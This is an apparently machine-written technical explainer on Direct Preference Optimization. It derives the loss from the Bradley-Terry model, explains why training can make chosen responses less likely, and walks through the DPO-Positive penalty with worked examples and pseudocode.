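# Penalties That Keep the Chosen Response Likely in DPO Training: DPO-Positive and Modified Bradley-Terry Models

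## DPO, the Bradley-Terry model and implicit rewards

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has labeled as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score highly on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct,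 Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the better and worse answers, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers and lowers the worse one further. In February 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty inside the loss whenever the better answer is less likely than it was under the starting model. The original loss, which this penalty modifies, is based on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

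### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, gives a simple example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

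Real pairs are longer and come from several sources. Rafailov and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts that human labellers had compared, and on 170,000 dialogues that each end in two candidate replies. According to Lambert, most popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model judging the outputs of others. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. So a pair may contain responses that the model being trained would never have written.

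The label also usually doesn't show how much raters agreed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets either use a single rater or release only the majority's choice. A pair that split its raters 51 to 49 then gets the same label as a unanimous one.

DPO works with the probability of a whole response. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

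$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, which this literature calls a policy, and the logarithms are natural. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens. Log-probabilities of whole responses are large negative numbers even when the model fits the text well. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69.

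Before DPO, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to give high probability to a set of example responses. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, starts as an identical copy, and DPO then updates its parameters $\theta$. Where no fine-tuned model was available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, to bring the reference model closer to the distribution the pairs came from. This step makes the chosen responses more likely but gives the model no information about what makes them better than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues tried it on several models and found no significant gain in how often the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

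### The Bradley-Terry model

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes the Bradley-Terry model's origin in sensory testing, where judges compare tastes or smells that have no natural measuring scale. Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929. Each item $i$ has a positive worth $p_i$, and a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. In one taste test of four versions of a product, the fitted worths of versions 1 and 2 were 0.108 and 0.519, so the model predicts that a taster will pick version 2 over version 1 with probability 0.519/0.627, or about 0.83. The tasters actually picked version 2 in 112 of 140 comparisons, a share of 0.80.

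Worths have no natural unit. Doubling all of them changes no probability, so Bradley fixes the scale by requiring them to sum to 1. Work on language models writes each worth as the exponential of a reward, $p = e^{r}$, which gives

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_a)}}{e^{r(x,y_a)} + e^{r(x,y_b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than" in the judge's eyes and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Multiplying every worth by a constant now becomes adding a constant $c$ to every reward, and the constant drops out:

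$$\frac{e^{r_a + c}}{e^{r_a + c} + e^{r_b + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{r_a}}{e^{c}\,(e^{r_a} + e^{r_b})} = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}}$$

Preference comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward, however many are collected, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 5 and 3 predict the same choices as rewards of −95 and −97. The constant added to the rewards can even differ from prompt to prompt, since judges only compare answers to the same prompt.

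Developers fit a reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends the Bradley-Terry model because its loss is simple, not because it captures every source of variation in preferences. For example, the basic model has no outcome for ties, so a labeller who finds two responses equally good must still pick one.

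### Deriving DPO in four steps

The derivation begins with the objective of RLHF. Given a reward function $r$, find the policy that earns a high expected reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

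The second step is to solve this problem exactly. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The formula is impractical to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

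Third, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Any reward function can now be read off from its own optimal policy, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone.

Last, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference, just as the constant $c$ did:

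$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

What remains contains only log-probabilities that two passes through a model can supply. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$ and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives DPO. Write the implicit rewards, with the log of each ratio as a difference of logs, as

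$$r_w = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big], \qquad r_l = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

They are "implicit" because no separate reward model computes them. A positive implicit reward means that a response has become more likely than under the reference model, and a negative one means that it has become less likely. The difference $r_w - r_l$ is the reward margin, and the loss on one pair is

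$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Discarding $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not reduce expressive power. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant, exactly one has the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because probabilities must sum to 1 over all responses. But the loss involves only two of those responses. Both $r_w$ and $r_l$ can fall by the same amount without changing the loss if the lost probability goes to other responses, and the data contain no information about which ones should receive it.

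The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(r_l - r_w)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with respect to the parameters. A descent step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$: towards a more likely chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and it fades towards 0 as the margin grows. The weight matters in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. The two gradients always enter with equal and opposite coefficients. Because both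 responses share the same parameters, the step along $-g_l$ can undo the gain from $g_w$, which is where the fall in the chosen response's probability begins.

### One pair at β = 0.1

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments. Suppose that after some training the chosen response's log-probability has dropped by 4 relative to the reference model, and the rejected response's by 20. The implicit rewards are

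$$r_w = 0.1 \times (-4) = -0.4, \qquad r_l = 0.1 \times (-20) = -2.0$$

The margin is $-0.4 - (-2.0) = 1.6$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.6) \approx 0.18$. At the start of training, when the two models were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss has fallen even though the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely than before ($e^{4} \approx 55$). Spread over 100 tokens, that is a fall of only about 4% in the typical token's probability, small enough to miss when reading samples.

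Quite different outcomes produce the same loss:

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | Margin | Loss | Chosen response compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | unchanged |
| +6 | −10 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.18 | about 400 times more likely |
| −4 | −20 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 1.6 | 0.18 | about 55 times less likely |
| −40 | −56 | −4.0 | −5.6 | 1.6 | 0.18 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ times less likely |

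The gradient weight is also the same in the last three rows, $\sigma(-1.6) \approx 0.17$. We therefore can't tell from the loss or the gradient weight whether training is making the chosen responses more or less likely.

Training also has no natural stopping point at a margin of 1.6. Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a pair when the true share of raters who favour the chosen response is known. For a share of 83% and $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios should differ by about 16, as they do in this example. With only one label per pair, however, DPO treats every preference as certain. The loss on each pair then keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it.

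### Preference accuracy and likelihood retention

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs with a positive reward margin. The pair above counts as correct, as does any pair in which the rejected response's log-probability fell further than the chosen one's.

A model can have a positive margin and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −90 and the rejected one −60. After the changes in the example, the values are −94 and −80. The margin is still 1.6, but the rejected response remains more than a million times likelier than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues define "ranking accuracy" as the share of pairs in which the chosen response's raw probability is at least as high as the rejected one's, and in 2024 they measured 42% for Zephyr-7B-DPO on one validation set. The figure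 is low partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Dividing each log-probability by length raised it to 54%.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies policies of this sort, which narrow the reference model's preference for the rejected response but still give that response the higher probability. It concludes that DPO matches RLHF only if RLHF's best policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. That seems too strong, because $\log Z(x)$ cancels whether or not this condition holds, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's own optimum can give the rejected response the higher probability when the reference model prefers it strongly enough. They are still right that a positive margin shows an improvement relative to the reference model but doesn't show which response the trained model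 is more likely to give.

Likelihood retention means that the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, or $r_w \geq 0$. The worked pair does not meet this condition, since $r_w = -0.4$. When chosen responses lose log-probability while the preference loss improves, researchers call it likelihood displacement. Hugging Face's trainer logs preference accuracy on the current data as "rewards/accuracies" and the average of $r_w$ as "rewards/chosen". The latter turns negative when chosen responses have, on average, become less likely, but it can be positive even if some of them have.

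## Why DPO can make the chosen response less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They measure it by the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training set, but also apply the term to a single pair whose chosen response fell in log-probability.

Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must gain whatever the chosen and rejected ones lose. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If the chosen answer to a geography question is "Paris", displacement is benign when the probability moves to "It's Paris" and catastrophic when it moves to "Lyon". In mathematics, almost any displacement is catastrophic because few answers are correct.

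*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a very long run of GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of dialogues. The average log-probability of the chosen responses was −247.2 at epoch 1, −280.5 at epoch 100 and −308.3 at epoch 1,000. The average for the rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9. Developers rarely train for more than a few epochs, so the direction of this change is more informative than its size. The fall can also start late. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen reward under DPO rose at first and dropped markedly only after about 1,000 steps.

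### One gradient step on one pair

The DPO gradient from the previous section explains how this can happen. A descent step with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(r_l - r_w) > 0$$

For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately its gradient multiplied by $\Delta\theta$, so

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

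Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive these formulas and call the coupling "gradient entanglement". The term $\|g_w\|^2$ is what the chosen response gains from its own gradient. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far the two gradients overlap, and the chosen response loses that much when the step pushes the rejected response down. The chosen response therefore becomes less likely when

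$$g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$$

Subtracting the two changes gives $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The gap between the responses grows whether or not the chosen one falls. For example, take $g_w = (1, 0)$ and three possible rejected gradients:

| $g_l$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | +0.50 C | −0.75 C | +1.25 C |
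| (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.50 C | −1.75 C | +1.25 C |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 | +0.50 C | +0.21 C | +0.29 C |

The gap widens equally in the top two rows, but the chosen response becomes more likely in one and less likely in the other. In the bottom row, even the rejected response becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues point out that this is a problem when the aim is to stop a model from producing certain responses.

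For the chosen response to become less likely, the gradients must overlap and the rejected response must have the larger one. If $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, the condition becomes $\cos\phi > \|g_w\| / \|g_l\|$, and a cosine can't exceed 1. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often does have the larger gradient. One likely reason is that less probable tokens tend to have larger gradients, because the gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. As DPO makes the rejected response less likely, its gradient may grow large enough to make the chosen response less likely too. That would fit the early rise and later fall in ACPO's experiments.

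The formulas describe one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. In a batch, every other pair adds its own term, which can make the chosen response more or less likely.

### How shared words create overlap

The gradients of two responses overlap most where the responses contain the same words. Yuan and colleagues analyze pairs that differ in a single token in the middle. The two gradients cancel before that token because the responses and their contexts are identical. Training makes the chosen response's version of the differing token more likely. The tokens after it are the same in both responses but have slightly different contexts, and training makes them less likely in the chosen response.

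The drop in the chosen response's probability depends on an assumption from the DPOP paper that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Suppose the next shared token has probability 0.99 in the chosen response and 0.95 in the rejected one. The upward push on its score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the downward push is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. To the extent that the model treats the two contexts alike, the larger downward push makes the token less likely in both. A longer shared ending adds more of these decreases, which can outweigh the gain at the one token where the responses differ.

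Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the chosen response rose. When both responses continued with "sentiment", its probability fell, and it fell more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the two gradients was negative for single words and rose with the length of the shared ending.

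This suggests that DPO should not make the chosen response less likely when both responses are one token long. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model in which only the last layer is trained and the probability is initially spread evenly over some set of tokens.

### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues found large drops in the chosen token's probability in this setting. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, in which the model must agree or disagree with a statement in one token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single random prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest drop from each run.

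| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; several forms of "yes" |
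| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; yes, Yeah |

The largest fall in the table was for "Yes", which Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering. This was benign, because the tokens that gained probability were "yes" and versions of the word with a leading space. The smaller fall for "Sure" did more harm, because some of its probability went to "No" and "Never". The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to its harm. In these experiments, the catastrophic cases came from preference pairs whose two responses had similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

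### Embeddings and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues explain these results by looking at how a model computes probabilities. At each position, the network produces a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$. The dot product $W_z \cdot h$ is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

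When both responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$. If the scores of likely alternatives rise more than the chosen token's score, the chosen token loses probability.

Training on "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as in this example with invented numbers. Let the unembeddings be (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 3) for "Yes". Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" removes the component they share and leaves (0, 2). Adding this difference to $h$ raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 6, and lowers that of "Never" by 2. Suppose the probabilities were 0.60 for "No", 0.35 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never". The probability-weighted average rise among the alternatives to "No" is then (0.35 × 6 − 0.05 × 2)/0.40 = 5, which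 is more than 2, so "No" becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues often found that, in real models, much of the difference vector pointed away from the chosen token's unembedding. Since directions in this space often correspond to meaning, tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning can gain.

Their theorem for single tokens states that the downward push on the chosen token grows with

$$W_{y_w} \cdot W_{y_l} \;+ \sum_{z \neq y_w,\, y_l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\; W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

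The first term measures the similarity of the chosen and rejected tokens. The sum measures how strongly the step favors other tokens, with more weight on likely ones. The unembeddings are also trained, which always pushes the chosen token's probability up. If $h$ is frozen, only that upward push remains, and Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can't become less likely. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' proof for single-token responses, which also assumes a frozen $h$. When $h$ can change, the chosen token's probability may rise, as in the GPT-2 test, or fall, as in the Persona experiments.

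Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. Dot products between the chosen response's embeddings and the rejected one's mostly push the chosen response down, and dot products among its own embeddings mostly push it up. The exact formula weights each product by a coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues measured, so they set them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

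$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. The score has the same form as $g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_w\|^2$, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Computing the score requires only one forward pass over the data and no training.

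Razin and colleagues tested the score with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a separate model on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell further with each step up in score, though it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Response length may partly explain why the score predicted these changes. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings were positive on UltraFeedback, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a length-adjusted version of the score.

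### Rival explanations

Earlier papers proposed other causes for the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues suggested that models lack the capacity to separate the chosen and rejected responses, or that many training examples interfere with each other. Like Pal and colleagues, they also pointed to long responses. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) attributed the fall to the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO.

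The single-token experiments show that displacement can occur without any of these conditions. A model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity to learn one token for one prompt, and there are no other training examples to interfere. Razin and colleagues also skipped the fine-tuning phase in some runs, and the chosen tokens still became less likely.

These factors can still make displacement worse. For example, training on a second prompt, with "Sure" chosen and "Maybe" rejected, can also raise the probability of "Sure" on the first prompt and lower that of its chosen answer, "Yes", even if the two pairs don't contradict each other. According to Razin and colleagues' analysis, this happens when the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings and the model already gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt.

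Pal and colleagues also attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. The single-token experiments can't test this, because any two different tokens are one edit apart. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the percentile tests with edit distance in place of the CHES score. Chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset, including those where the paired responses had very similar wording, so edit distance is a poor predictor on ordinary datasets. It still matters for pairs built by changing one word, although the sentiment experiment shows that the length of the text after that word matters too.

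Ren and Sutherland offered another explanation, the "squeezing effect". When training pushes down a response that is already unlikely, the softmax moves most of the freed probability to whatever was already most likely. They demonstrated this in a linear model with fixed features. Razin and colleagues object that in this model the upward push on the chosen response outweighs the squeezing, since this is the frozen-$h$ case, in which the chosen token can't fall. Squeezing may still contribute in a full network, but the linear model doesn't show that it causes displacement.

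### Measurements from Gradient-Gated DPO

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, build on the squeezing account and measure where the probability goes. They trained Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic's HH data, starting from a fine-tuned model, and recorded these average changes in log-probability:

| Responses | Change under DPO |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
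| The model's most likely output | +5.85 |

Although the margin grew by 14.45, as it would in successful training, a chosen response whose log-probability fell by 11.90 became about 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated responses lost even more log-probability than the rejected ones. Probability had concentrated on outputs that the model already favored.

Mouiche and Bahi argue that most of the damage occurs after the rejected response has become very unlikely. Lowering its probability further barely improves the ranking but keeps reducing the probability of other responses. As the margin grows, the weight $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$ also shrinks. Because this weight multiplies the chosen response's gradient too, training does less to raise that response's probability again. In this setting, the average weight fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples.

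To test the diagnosis, they weakened the push on rejected responses that were already unlikely. The chosen responses then gained about 1.2 instead of losing 11.9. This is good evidence that excessive pushing causes much of the fall in this model. The test doesn't isolate squeezing, because a weaker push also reduces the gradient overlap term and keeps the weight on the chosen response higher for longer.

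The fall varied widely between models and datasets. On the HH data, chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses rose by 1.13. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine whether displacement occurs.

### When a fall is expected or harmless

Rafailov and colleagues argue that developers should expect chosen responses to become less likely. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference model:

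$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is zero when training begins and negative once the two models differ. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble its output, so their average implicit reward should become negative too.

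An experiment with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries fits this account. When the model was fine-tuned before DPO, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero.

The argument holds only if the chosen responses are distributed like samples from the reference model. Fine-tuning on a limited dataset achieves this approximately at best. If a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and the reference model never trained on them, the identity doesn't require their average log-probability to fall. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the identity fixes only the average of $r_w + r_l$, at $-2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The average log-probability of the chosen responses can then rise, as long as that of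 the rejected responses falls by more.

A fall can be unavoidable without being desirable. The identity holds for any model that differs from the reference, including a bad one, and it doesn't limit the size of the fall. The best policy under RLHF may also make chosen responses less likely, but DPO isn't necessarily moving towards that policy. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that with one label per pair, the policies that minimize DPO's loss don't depend on the reference model at all, unlike the best policy under RLHF. Early stopping keeps the trained model closer to the reference in practice, but such constraints can also break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that lowering the probability of all the training data in favor of responses outside it could cause overfitting.

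Whether the fall does harm depends mostly on which responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where many replies are acceptable and DPO has worked well. They found it harmful in safety training, where models trained to prefer one refusal over another began to comply with unsafe requests. For long responses, their theory doesn't yet predict in general which kinds of response will become more likely.

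Yuan and colleagues add that the source of the chosen responses matters. If the model being trained generated them, it may be unclear whether they should become more likely, since "chosen" only means better than one alternative. If they are expert solutions to mathematics or coding problems, or the output of a stronger model that developers want a smaller one to imitate, their probability should rise or at least not fall.

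## The DPO-Positive penalty, step by step

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive changes DPO only for pairs whose chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. For those pairs, raising the chosen response's probability lowers the loss much more than in DPO. Hu and colleagues say the method is meant to keep log-likelihoods high when the two responses in a pair differ by only a few edits, a case in which DPO can lose accuracy.

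Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, restate the loss on one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. They use $\lambda = 5$, the original authors' setting, together with $\beta = 0.1$.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives the same loss with $\beta$ multiplying a bracket that contains both the log-ratios and the penalty. The two forms are equivalent because $\beta$ is positive. In code, a programmer who computes the penalty from the raw log-ratio can easily forget to multiply it by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this makes the penalty ten times too strong, so $\lambda = 5$ acts like $\lambda = 50$.

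In pseudocode, one training step looks like this:

```
for each pair (x, y_w, y_l) in the batch:
    r_w = beta * (logp_model(y_w | x) - logp_reference(y_w | x))
    r_l = beta * (logp_model(y_l | x) - logp_reference(y_l | x))
    penalty = lambda * max(0, -r_w)
    loss = -log(sigmoid(r_w - r_l - penalty))
average the losses and update the model, but not the reference
```

Only the penalty line and the term it adds to the loss are new. DPO already computes every quantity used in them, so the method takes almost no extra time. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the UltraFeedback dataset in 6 hours and 10 minutes with either loss.

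*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) also uses the abbreviation "DPOP", but for an unrelated method that penalizes the reference model's most likely response.

### The margin on either side of the reference level

The term $\max(0, -r_w)$ equals 0 when $r_w$ is positive or zero, and $-r_w$ when $r_w$ is negative. Substituting each value gives the penalized margin $m$:

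$$m = \begin{cases} r_w - r_l & \text{if } r_w \geq 0 \\ (1+\lambda)\,r_w - r_l & \text{if } r_w < 0 \end{cases}$$

The two formulas agree at $r_w = 0$, so the loss has a kink there but no jump. With $\lambda = 5$, each unit by which the chosen response's log-probability falls below the reference level reduces the margin six times as much as in DPO. Above that level, a one-unit increase has the same effect on the margin as in DPO.

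The penalty depends on the log-probability of the whole response, so the same drop per token produces a larger penalty for a longer response. If every token of the chosen response becomes 1% less likely, the log-ratio is about −1 for a 100-token response and about −10 for a 1,000-token response. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the penalties are about 0.5 and 5. Gains on some tokens can also offset losses on others. If the word where the chosen and rejected responses differ gains enough probability, the words after it can become less likely while the chosen response as a whole stays at its reference level.

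### The gradient and the new condition for a fall

Cho and colleagues differentiate the loss only with respect to the rejected response's probability. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters isn't in their paper, but it follows from the chain rule in the same way as DPO's:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(a\,g_w - g_l\big), \qquad a = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_w > 0 \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if } r_w < 0 \end{cases}$$

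Here the penalty multiplies the chosen response's gradient by $1+\lambda$. It also makes $m$ smaller, which raises the weight $\sigma(-m)$ on both gradients. At exactly $r_w = 0$ the slope is undefined, and the value software uses depends on how the programmer coded the maximum.

A small step on one pair with the penalty active changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big((1+\lambda)\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

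$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big((1+\lambda)\,g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

with $C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The chosen response therefore becomes more likely when

$$(1+\lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 > g_w \cdot g_l$$

In DPO the left-hand side is $\|g_w\|^2$. With the penalty, the chosen response's likelihood can fall only if $\cos\phi > (1+\lambda)\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. When $\lambda = 5$, a fall requires the rejected response's gradient to be more than six times as long as the chosen one's.

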